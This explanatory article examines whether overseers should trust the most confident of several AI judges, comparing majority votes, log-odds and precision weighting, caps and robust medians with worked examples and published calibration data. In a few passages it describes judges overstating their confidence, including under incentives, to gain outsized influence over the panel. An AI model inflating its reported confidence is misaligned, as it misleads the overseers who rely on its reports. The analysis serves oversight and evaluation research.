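# Should overseers trust the most confident judge among several AI evaluators?

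## Panels of AI evaluators and the confidence they report

In AI research, a judge is a model that evaluates another model's output. It may score the output, choose the better of two outputs, or estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Developers use judges because people cannot grade text as fast as AI systems produce it. Any single judge makes mistakes, so developers often have several evaluate the same item. A panel is a group of judges together with a rule for combining their verdicts. The overseer is the person or system that uses those verdicts to make a decision.

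Suppose three judges compare two answers, A and B, to a medical question. Two prefer A, each with 60% confidence, meaning the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict being right. The third prefers B with 97% confidence. A majority vote picks A, while an overseer who follows the most confident judge picks B. The third judge may have detected a wrong dosage that the other two missed, in which case their two low-confidence votes should not outweigh its verdict. Or it may report 97% on nearly everything. The three numbers are the same in both cases, so the overseer needs to know how they were produced and how often verdicts with similar reported confidence have been right in the past.

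### Judges, reward models and panels

Most judges are general-purpose language models with a grading prompt. The judge may score a single answer, check it against a reference answer, or choose the better of two answers. People running such two-answer comparisons commonly try both orders, because the order can affect the verdict.

A reward model is a more specialised evaluator. Developers train it to score outputs numerically, then use the scores to train another model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, describes the standard approach. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers they preferred get the higher scores. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the model's estimated probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so a lead of one point means about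 73%.

The most familiar use of AI judges is scoring benchmarks. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and gave each response four scores. This required more than 10,000 gradings, too many for the expert doctors to do, so the researchers had three AI models score every response and took the mean.

Judges also supply rewards during training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a judge that receives a question, an answer and one criterion from a grading rubric, and outputs True or False. If the output is True, the model being trained receives a fixed reward for that criterion. The training algorithm in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) samples several answers to each question and trains the model on their relative rewards. The model therefore learns nothing if the judge gives every answer the same score, and is trained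 toward worse answers if the judge ranks them wrongly. A third use is debate, a proposed method of oversight in which AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which argument is stronger.

In early 2024 the usual judge was one large model, most often OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected that this was expensive and that models tend to favour their own outputs. As judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among a group of chatbots, while human voters ranked it fourth. Its verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt. With different instructions, its agreement with human graders on one set of questions ranged from 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku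 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5), which cost seven to eight times less to run and on the whole agreed better with people.

Those models are long out of date, but the case for mixing developers does not depend on them. Mixing is meant to keep one model's preferences from deciding the result. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of AI panels that check database code, reports that single judges are still common on public leaderboards. The 2024 panel combined right-or-wrong verdicts by majority vote and averaged scores from 1 to 5. Neither method accounts for how sure each judge was, though Verga and colleagues noted that other voting functions might also work well.

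### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) prompted judges to choose the better of two outputs, give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and write an explanation. The model generates the score as text, just as it does the explanation.

Another way to measure a judge's confidence is to read the probability of its answer token. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before writing each one, it computes a raw score for every possible next token. If the verdict is a single letter, the overseer can convert the raw scores for "A" and "B" into two probabilities that add up to one. For example, raw scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B give A a probability of 82%. Tian and colleagues use the larger probability as the confidence. Gulati and Wunder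 (2026) do the same in *Auditing the Judge* for a judge that answers YES or NO to whether a solution is correct. If the judge gives a numerical grade, the probabilities spread over the whole scale, and a wider spread indicates that the judge is more undecided.

Token probabilities depend on the text before the verdict, so they are less objective than they look. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared judges that wrote out their reasoning before grading with judges that graded at once. When GPT-4o scored single answers on a standard test set, the average standard deviation of its grades was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model settling on one line of reasoning, which removes the initial doubt. The token probability then reflects confidence in the verdict given that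 reasoning, and leaves out any doubt about the reasoning. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a larger effect in models that answered questions rather than judged. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

An overseer can also measure a judge's confidence by repeating the question. Tian and colleagues gave the judge each comparison ten times, using a setting that varies its output between runs. They took the majority answer as the verdict and its share of the ten answers as the confidence, so eight votes for A meant 80%. This method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but it takes ten queries per comparison instead of one.

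Reward models allow two further methods. The first is to train the model to output a variance along with its score. The model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has two output layers, one for the mean of the reward and one for the logarithm of its standard deviation. Its training objective lowers the variance when the model ranks a pair of answers correctly and raises it when the model ranks them wrongly. The model's stated precision is one divided by the variance it reports.

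The other method is to train several reward models, an ensemble, and measure how far their scores spread. *RewardUQ* uses the standard deviation of the members' scores. If three members give an answer 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0, the ensemble's score is 2.5 and its uncertainty is about 0.46. An overseer can use this uncertainty to decide whether to distrust the ensemble on a particular answer, but not to choose between its members. The same is true of the split in a panel's votes, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, treats as a confidence level: high when a panel of three is unanimous, medium when it splits two to one, and low when all three differ. On this scale, the panel in the medical example has medium confidence in A, whatever confidence the third judge reports.

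These figures differ in how easily a judge can misstate them. A stated number is the easiest to misstate, because a model can write any number. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, told a model its true chance of success at a task and gave it an incentive to win the work. The model still overstated its confidence. Token probabilities are harder to manipulate. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that these probabilities are by-products of computing the answer, and that ordinary training gives a model no way to adjust them separately from its correctness. They leave open whether training aimed at breaking that link could succeed. Many providers of closed models do not release token probabilities, which leaves the overseer with only the model's text.

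The overseer itself counts how often a judge's repeated samples agree, although a judge that gives the same wrong answer every time will score 100%. A reward model's trained variance falls somewhere between a stated confidence and an outside measure. The model doesn't state it in words, but training still shapes it, and training that rewarded small variances would produce small variances. The spread of scores across an ensemble is the hardest measure for any one member to control, since it depends on the other members' scores. Gulati and Wunder add another outside measure, a small classifier, or probe, that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether the solution under review is correct. The probe requires access to the model's internals and solutions already marked right or wrong.

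### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence can be informative in two separate ways. A judge has good calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. It has good discrimination if it is more confident in its correct verdicts than in its incorrect ones, whatever its average confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

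Three measures recur in this literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect.

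The table applies them to three invented judges. Each gives 100 verdicts and gets 70 right.

| What the judge reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% on the 70 it gets right, 85% on the 30 it gets wrong | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 90% on 50 items (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The judge in the top row has calibration but no discrimination. The judge in the middle row reports confidence that is far too high, but it discriminates so well that an overseer who knew the pattern could pick out every error. Only the judge in the last row has some of both properties. The first two judges have nearly equal Brier scores because the Brier score penalises a lack of either property.

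Under the maximum-confidence rule, the overseer adopts the verdict of the most confident judge and ignores the others. This also requires confidence to be comparable across judges, which none of these measures tests directly. If the judges from the top two rows are on the same panel, the overseer will follow the inflated one every time, including on the 30 items it gets wrong, because 85% is more than 70%. Perfect discrimination within one judge does not prevent this. If every judge on the panel were calibrated, 85% from one would mean the same as 85% from another. AUROC is a poor guide for a second reason. Gulati and Wunder prove that it averages a judge's ability to flag errors over every possible cut-off, from the least confident verdicts to the most, so two judges with equal AUROC can differ a good deal on their most confident verdicts, which are the ones the overseer adopts under this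 rule.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The candidates differ in what gives a judge its influence, and in the medical example they do not agree on the answer.

| Rule | What sets a judge's influence | Two judges for A at 60%, one for B at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Every judge counts the same | A |
| Plain average | Every judge counts the same, but extreme probabilities move the average further | B (the average probability that A is better is 41%) |
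| Confidence weighting | The confidence it reports | A or B, depending on the formula |
| Maximum-confidence rule | All of it goes to the most confident judge | B |
| Track-record weights | Its measured accuracy on earlier items | Depends on the judges' records |

The plain average already takes confidence into account implicitly, because averaging probabilities gives the 97% judge more influence than a single vote would. Confidence weighting does so explicitly. The term covers any rule under which a judge's influence rises with its reported confidence, and these rules behave quite differently. The simplest one in Tian and colleagues adds up the confidence on each side, so A wins by 1.20 to 0.97. Another of their rules also divides each judge's confidence by its entropy, a measure of how undecided the judge is, and on these numbers B wins.

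The maximum-confidence rule is the extreme case, and developers have used it in training. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a reward model with several output heads, each producing a mean and a standard deviation. For every answer, the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation becomes the main reward. They combined this reward with a pessimistic term that uses the worst case across the heads.

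Track-record weights don't depend on what a judge reports about itself. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) includes a version that estimates each judge's accuracy on part of the data and uses it to weight votes on the rest. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates each judge's error rates with a statistical model and weights its vote by how much that vote should shift the odds. These weights are the same for every item in the category where the overseer measured them. If a judge with an excellent record is guessing on the medical question, its weight will not reflect that, but its reported confidence might.

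Some panels use other kinds of rules. *Vibe Coding on Trial* accepts a piece of code only if every judge approves it, which suits cases where accepting bad code does much more harm than rejecting good code. Tian and colleagues also tried giving another model all the verdicts, confidence scores and written explanations and having it make the final decision. That model produces its own confidence score, and the overseer has to decide how far to trust that score too.

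## The arithmetic of weighting by confidence

Under certain conditions, weighting judges by confidence is the most accurate way to combine their verdicts. One formula gives the exact weights for numerical scores, and another gives them for choices between two answers. With either formula, a single judge that overstates its confidence can make the panel less accurate than a plain average or a majority vote.

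### Weights for scores

Suppose two judges score the same answer. Each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error that averages zero over many items. The typical size of a judge's error is its standard deviation, s, and the square of that is its variance. The overseer gives the first judge weight w and the second 1 − w. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the pooled score is

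V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂²

The best w minimizes V, which happens where the derivative of V, 2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂², is zero. Rearranging gives w / (1 − w) = s₂² / s₁², so each judge's weight is proportional to one over its variance. A judge whose standard deviation is half another's gets four times the weight.

The same holds for larger panels. A judge's precision is one over its variance, and its weight is its share of the panel's total precision. The pooled score's precision equals that total. Adding a judge therefore always helps a little, even if the judge is very imprecise, provided the overseer knows how imprecise it is.

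Bates and Granger, in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2001), applied this approach to two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They objected to the usual practice among statisticians and businessmen of keeping only the better of two forecasts, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. They based their weights on each forecast's past errors, whereas confidence weighting bases them on each judge's self-reported confidence. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of this research, state that if the forecasts are unbiased and their error variances stay the same over time, the pooled forecast has an error variance no larger than that of the best single forecast.

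In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to AI judges. They query each judge several times on each item, estimate its variance from the scatter of its scores, and decide how to spend the rest of a fixed budget. They prove that the best plan spends each item's whole allotment on the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. This resembles the maximum-confidence rule, but it assumes that every judge is unbiased, so that its repeated scores average out to the truth. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time has no scatter, so it would get the whole budget. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is an idealisation, which may hold approximately after calibration.

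### Weights for verdicts

When judges choose between answers A and B, Bayes' rule gives the weight of each vote. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone judges them, and a judge that is right with probability p votes for A. It casts that vote with probability p if A is better and 1 − p if B is better, so the vote multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p). A vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. If the judges' errors are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each judge therefore adds log(p/(1 − p)), its log-odds, to the answer it votes for, and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be the better one.

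With natural logarithms, a judge at 50% has a weight of 0, a judge at 75% has 1.10 and a judge at 95% has 2.94. In the medical example, the two judges that prefer A at 60% contribute 0.41 each, and the judge that prefers B at 97% contributes 3.48. B wins, with a probability of 93%. It would take nine judges at 60% to outvote the confident one. Adding up raw confidence, the simplest rule Tian and colleagues tried, picks A. That rule gives a judge at 60% three-fifths of the influence of a judge at 100%, although a 60% verdict is not much better than a coin toss.

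The classical source for these weights is Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, who studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right action. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, proved the same theorem and found that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. The result now appears in work on combining language models, including *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026).

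Shapley and Grofman's examples show how much the best rule depends on the members' accuracy. In a group of five where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, one of the best members deciding alone is right 90% of the time and a majority vote 87.7%. Log-odds weighting is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. In a group of three at 55%, 60% and 70%, the strongest member should decide alone, because a majority vote would be right only 67% of the time. If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, a majority vote becomes the best rule, at 72%.

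*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the models' errors are independent, log-odds weighting is strictly more accurate than any single model unless that model's log-odds are at least as large as those of all the others combined. The maximum-confidence rule is right for verdicts under this same condition. For scores, following one judge is never quite the best choice, because every other judge adds some precision. The paper also shows that a majority vote is optimal when all the models are equally accurate.

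With more than two possible answers, the weight becomes log(mp/(1 − p)), where m is the number of wrong answers. If there are four possible answers, a judge that is right 40% of the time still gets a positive weight, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses this version for groups of language models and counts only the answers the models actually gave.

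In all of these theorems, p is a judge's accuracy, which stays the same from item to item. Confidence weighting replaces p with the confidence the judge reports on each item. The replacement is valid if the judge is calibrated for each answer. If A and B are equally likely beforehand to be better, such a judge is four times as likely to report an 80% probability for A when A is better as when B is, so the right factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The judge is more useful than its average accuracy suggests, because it gets more weight on the items it understands than on the ones it doesn't.

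### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the judges' reports are accurate. A stated standard deviation must match the actual size of the judge's errors, and stated confidence must be calibrated. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) found that when a leading model judged dice whose true bias was known, its stated confidence did not predict its error.

Weighting by confidence also requires each judge to report how uncertain it is about its own estimate, which can differ from how much human experts disagree. When experts disagree about an answer, an accurate judge should predict a wide spread of expert scores, but it may still estimate the centre of that spread precisely. An overseer who reads the spread as the judge's own error will give this judge too little weight, and may prefer a judge that fails to predict the disagreement.

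All the judges must use the same scale, both for scores and for uncertainty. If one judge reports a standard deviation and another reports the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large, the second gets only a quarter of the weight it should have. Differences in how generously judges score are harder to spot. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared 16 judges' scores with GPT-4 reference scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Three Claude models scored truthfulness 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the reference on average, while the small model Gemma 4B scored it about 0.5 higher. A constant offset like this does not widen the scatter of a judge's scores, so a variance estimated from that scatter will not reflect it.

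If all the judges share a bias, no set of weights can remove it. When every judge overrates long answers by one point, every weighted average of their scores for those answers is one point too high. The formulas also hold only when the judges' errors are independent. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, their precisions can't simply be added, and the best weights depend on how their errors vary together. Some of those weights can be negative, as *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* notes.

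The assumption that A and B start out equally likely is the easiest to relax. If 80% of the code that reaches a panel is correct, the overseer starts the total at log 4, or 1.39, in favour of "correct" and adds the judges' weights as before.

### Two panels with one overconfident judge

Three judges score an answer 6, 7 and 3 out of 10, and report standard deviations of 2, 2 and 0.5. Their stated precisions (1 divided by the variance) are 0.25, 0.25 and 4, so the third judge gets 4/4.5, or 89%, of the weight. The pooled score is 3.39, against a plain mean of 5.33. If the reported standard deviations are accurate, weighting roughly halves the standard deviation of the combined score, from 0.96 to 0.47.

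Now suppose the third judge's real standard deviation is 3. The weights stay the same, because they depend only on what the judges report, and so does the calculated error of 0.47. The real error of the pooled score is

√(0.056² × 4 + 0.056² × 4 + 0.889² × 9) = 2.67

The plain mean has an error of 1.37, about half as large. An overseer who knew the real figures would give the third judge 18% of the weight and get a score of 5.86, with an error of 1.28.

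Weighting by confidence becomes worse than the plain mean once the third judge's real standard deviation exceeds 1.13, a little over twice the reported 0.5. Even if the reported figure is accurate, weighting is no better than the plain mean if the judge also scores every answer about one point too low.

The third judge's score is 3.5 points below the average of the other two, which casts doubt on the reported uncertainties. If all three uncertainties were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap at least that large would appear on about 2% of items. If the third judge's real standard deviation were 3, it would appear on about 29%. The formula gives the same error of 0.47 whether or not the judges agree, so an overseer who relies on it should also check whether the judges' scores are compatible with the uncertainties they report.

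The same problem arises with verdicts. Suppose one judge prefers A with 95% confidence and two prefer B with 75% confidence each. Adding the log-odds gives 2.94 for A and 2.20 for B, so the overseer picks A. If the stated confidences are accurate, A has a 68% chance of being the better answer. But if the confident judge is right only 60% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1.5 in favour of B, so B has a 6/7 (86%) chance of being better.

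With these weights the first judge decides every item, because 2.94 is more than the other two can muster together. The panel is therefore exactly as accurate as that judge:

| True accuracy of the judge that reports 95% | Log-odds weights | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 79% |

Following the confident judge gains three percentage points over a majority vote if its reported accuracy is correct, but loses nineteen if its true accuracy is 60%. The judge must be right at least 90% of the time to justify its influence on this panel, so even a modest exaggeration, such as reporting 95% when the true figure is 88%, makes the weighting harmful.

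### Influence without a limit

A judge's weight before normalisation depends only on its own report, so a judge can gain any amount of influence by changing one number, whether through poor calibration or because something rewards it for doing so. Shapley and Grofman call it counterintuitive that, similarly, a person's best weight under the log-odds rule does not depend on the size of the group or the ability of its other members.

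In the scoring example, the other two judges have a combined precision of 0.5. If the third judge reports a standard deviation of s, its share of the weight is (1/s²) / (1/s² + 0.5). This is 89% at s = 0.5 and 99.5% at s = 0.1. As s approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, the pooled score approaches the third judge's score, and the calculated error approaches zero. Adding judges is a poor defence, because the overseer would need 400 judges that report 2 to match the weight of one that reports 0.1, and 40,000 to match one that reports 0.01.

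Log-odds weights grow more slowly. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence raises a judge's weight from 4.6 to 6.9, and each further nine adds another 2.3. Five judges at 75% can outvote one at 99%, and seven can outvote one at 99.9%. But at 100% the weight is infinite, and no number of less confident judges can outvote it. A judge can easily reach 100%, either by stating it or by giving the same answer every time the overseer repeats the question. If two judges report 100% for opposite answers, the formula gives no result.

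Zero variance can also be a sign of failure. When software cannot read a judge's output, it often records a default score such as 0. A judge that fails this way on every query has perfectly consistent scores, and an overseer who measures variance by repeating the question would give it all the weight.

### Caps, medians and robust means

The simplest remedy is to cap each judge's confidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability. Applied to a judge's reported confidence, that limit would cap its log-odds weight at 6.9. This would prevent infinite weights but would not change the verdict in the example above, where the confident judge reported only 95%. The two dissenters at 75% would win only if the overseer capped confidence below 90%.

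For scores, Lee and colleagues add a constant to every estimated standard deviation before calculating the weights, so that judges with almost no scatter don't destabilise the result. The constant is larger for wider scales and smaller when the overseer has made more trial queries. An overseer could do the same with stated uncertainties. If the constant is 1 point, the three judges in the example count as having standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1.5, and the third gets 67% of the weight. Even if the third judge reported a standard deviation of zero, it would get only 82%.

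A more drastic remedy is to ignore reported confidence. Research on forecasting gives some support for this. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle," in which simple averages often do better in practice than weights that should be superior, partly because equal weights have no estimation error. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. The weights that lost to simple averages in this literature were usually derived from measured errors, which are a better basis for weighting than a judge's own report of its confidence. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and changing them only with good knowledge of which method should be most accurate.

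A plain mean is still sensitive to extreme scores. If the third judge's score drops from 3 to 0, the mean falls from 5.33 to 4.33, while the median stays at 6. Forecasters also use the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, and the winsorised mean, which replaces them with the nearest remaining values. Armstrong recommends trimming for five or more forecasts. On a panel of three, trimming one score from each end leaves only the median. When judges choose between two answers, a majority vote serves the same purpose as the median.

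The protection comes from counting the judges equally. A median weighted by stated precision would not help in the example, because the third judge has 89% of the weight and the weighted median would be that judge's score of 3.

The next table applies each rule to the scores 6, 7 and 3. The errors are standard deviations, and the figures for the median assume normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Pooled score | Error if all reports are true | Error if the third judge's real deviation is 3 |
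|---|---|---|---|
| Third judge alone | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Stated precision | 3.39 | 0.47 | 2.67 |
| Stated precision, 1 point added to each deviation | 4.17 | 0.58 | 2.05 |
| Third judge's weight capped at 50% | 4.75 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| Median | 6.00 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Plain mean | 5.33 | 0.96 | 1.37 |

Following the third judge alone is worse than precision weighting in both cases. Among the other rules, those that do better when the report is false do worse when it is true. The right cap therefore depends on how often judges overstate their precision, and by how much. The median does slightly worse than the mean in the last column because the third judge is imprecise there but not biased. Its errors fall on both sides of the truth, and averaging partly cancels them.

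Medians have a clearer advantage when a judge fails in one direction. Acharya and colleagues study this case with a contamination model, a standard tool of robust statistics. Each judge usually gives a score that is right on average, but with some probability its score comes from an arbitrary distribution and may be a default of zero, the top of the scale or a value far outside it. The model does not use the judges' reported confidence.

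Under this model, each judge's bias is its failure probability times the distance between its average failed score and the truth, and the bias of the plain mean is the average of these biases. Acharya and colleagues prove that the bias of the mean has no upper limit, however many judges there are, because the model allows that distance to be any size. Adding judges reduces the weight of each bad score, but a sufficiently extreme score can offset the reduction. In practice, an overseer can reject scores outside the scale. With scores from 0 to 4 and a failure rate of 30%, this limits the bias to 1.2 points, which is still large.

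RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. Each judge scores several qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so its scores form a point in a multidimensional space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. To find it, the algorithm starts at the mean, weights each judge by one over its distance from the current point, calculates a new weighted average, and repeats until the point stops moving. A judge far from the others therefore has less influence, and reporting more confidence does not increase it.

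Taking a separate median for each quality is simpler but misses some failures. Suppose the true scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a broken judge gives 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but together they are 3.5 points from the true scores. A trimmed mean can catch such cases, but the overseer has to know roughly how many scores are bad. The geometric median doesn't need that estimate and tolerates bad judges as long as they make up less than half the panel, which allows one on a panel of three.

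Acharya and colleagues tested the method on three-judge panels drawn from 13 open-weight models, using three sets of answers with reference scores. They replaced 0% to 50% of the individual scores with bad ones and measured the typical error of the pooled result. When 30% of the scores were random combinations of the lowest and highest values, one panel's error was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median, an improvement of 19%. When they replaced scores with zeros or with the opposite of the truth, the two methods differed little.

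The mean and the geometric median differed most when bad scores could fall far outside the scale. When 40% of scores were bad, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median had an error of 9.2, a ratio of 540. But the scale ran only from 0 to 4, so an estimate that is off by 9.2 is useless too. At that rate, about 35% of items have at least two bad scores out of three, which is too many for the geometric median to be reliable. Checking that scores are within range would protect against this kind of failure better than either method.

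With no bad scores added, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher. When the researchers added unbiased noise instead of one-sided failures, the mean was slightly better, as theory predicts. They recommend the geometric median as the default because it adds little error and they consider biased failures the real threat. The case is weaker for panels that rarely fail. On two of the test sets, software could not read the judges' output in 0.6% and 3.4% of cases on average, though the rate was as high as 33% for the smallest model. Most of these rates are well below 10%, where the experiments with added failures began.

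The average loss may also hide larger losses on particular items. If two judges miss a wrong dosage and the third detects it, the third judge's score will be far from the others, and the geometric median will give it the least weight. A plain mean would give it more weight, and precision weighting would give it nearly all the weight if the third judge reported a small enough uncertainty.

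## How well AI judges' confidence predicts their accuracy

A judge's confidence can predict accuracy in two ways. A single judge may be right more often when it is more confident, and AUROC measures this. When two judges differ in confidence, the more confident one may also be right more often. The maximum-confidence rule depends on this second relationship, because it compares one judge's 97% confidence with another's 60%.

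An AI judge's confidence can help predict which of its own verdicts are right without showing which of several judges is most accurate. Suppose judge X reports 95% confidence on easy items and is right 60% of the time, and reports 90% on hard items and is right 40% of the time. Judge Y reports 80% on easy items and is right 90% of the time, and reports 70% on hard items and is right 75% of the time. Each judge is more accurate when it is more confident, so an overseer could use either judge's confidence to find its weaker verdicts. But an overseer who follows the more confident judge will follow X on every item, even though Y is more accurate on both easy and hard items.

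### Fourteen judges on the same 350 pairs

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. According to *GRP* (2025), a study of prompts for judges, 154 pairs test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. Tian and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the number the judge states, the share of ten repeated answers that agree, and the probability of the answer token.

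The table shows each judge's accuracy when it states its confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) under each method, in percentage points. Token-probability results cover eight of the models.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, repeated | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66% | 27 | 18 | – |
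| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31 | 15 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33 | 42 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

Another table in the paper seems to swap some of these models' summary scores. Qwen3's score is switched with DeepSeek-R1's, and DeepSeek-V3's with GPT-4o's, while GPT-4.1-mini has the score listed here for Gemini. The swapped models have similar calibration errors, so the overall pattern is the same whichever table is right.

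The most accurate judges had the smallest calibration errors, and the least accurate had the largest. When asked the same question ten times, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly the same answer each time, whether they were right or wrong, and their calibration errors rose to 35 points. DeepSeek-R1 and the two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on its output did better with repetition, partly because the majority of ten answers was more accurate than a single one. R1-Distill-Llama's accuracy rose from 60% to 72%.

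A judge's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level. With stated confidence, this upper limit is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 judges, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. Mistral-Nemo, the least accurate judge, has the highest limit. The correlation between limit and accuracy is about 0.2 across all 14 judges, and about zero without Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose limit is 70%. On this test set, an overseer could learn almost nothing about which judge was more accurate from which one sounded more confident.

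### Accuracy below chance

Random guessing would pick the better of two answers half the time, so an accuracy of 20% probably reflects how the verdicts were scored. *JudgeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test set, has the judge compare each pair of answers once in each order and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under that rule, random guessing scores 25%, and always preferring the first answer scores zero. Tian and colleagues do not state how they scored accuracy, but a judge scored on single verdicts would need a strong preference for wrong answers to get only 20%. *GRP* uses a stricter version of the two-order rule and gives this as one reason why some of its accuracies differ from those in *JudgeBench*.

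If Tian and colleagues did use both orders, part of the calibration error comes from the scoring. A judge's stated confidence of 95% applies to one verdict, but the scoring rule requires two consistent ones. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on single verdicts could be as high as 60%, in the extreme case where it contradicted itself on every pair it failed. Even that accuracy would be far below its stated confidence, which was above 90% on nearly nine in ten verdicts.

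### What 90% means from different judges

Tian and colleagues also report how accurate the judges were on their most confident verdicts. The next table covers four judges whose figures agree across the paper's tables. Its last column is calculated from the other three.

| Judge | Accuracy overall | Verdicts stated above 90% | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 38% | 83% | 51% |
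| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 59% | 71% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 43% | 54% | 33% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 89% | 20% | 26% |

Three of the four judges are more accurate when they state higher confidence. GPT-4.1 is right 83% of the time when it states more than 90% confidence and 51% of the time otherwise. R1-Distill-Llama's accuracy rises further at the top of its range, to 86% on the quarter of its verdicts where it states more than 95% confidence. The exception is Mistral-Nemo, whose confident verdicts are slightly less accurate than its others.

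The fourth column shows that the same stated confidence can correspond to an accuracy anywhere from 20% to 83%. In a panel of GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Nemo, the maximum-confidence rule would often favor the less accurate judge. Mistral-Nemo states more than 90% confidence on 89% of items, while GPT-4.1 states 90% or less on 62%. If the two judges' confidence is unrelated from item to item, Mistral-Nemo will be more confident on at least 55% of items. On those items, GPT-4.1 is right about half the time and Mistral-Nemo about a fifth of the time.

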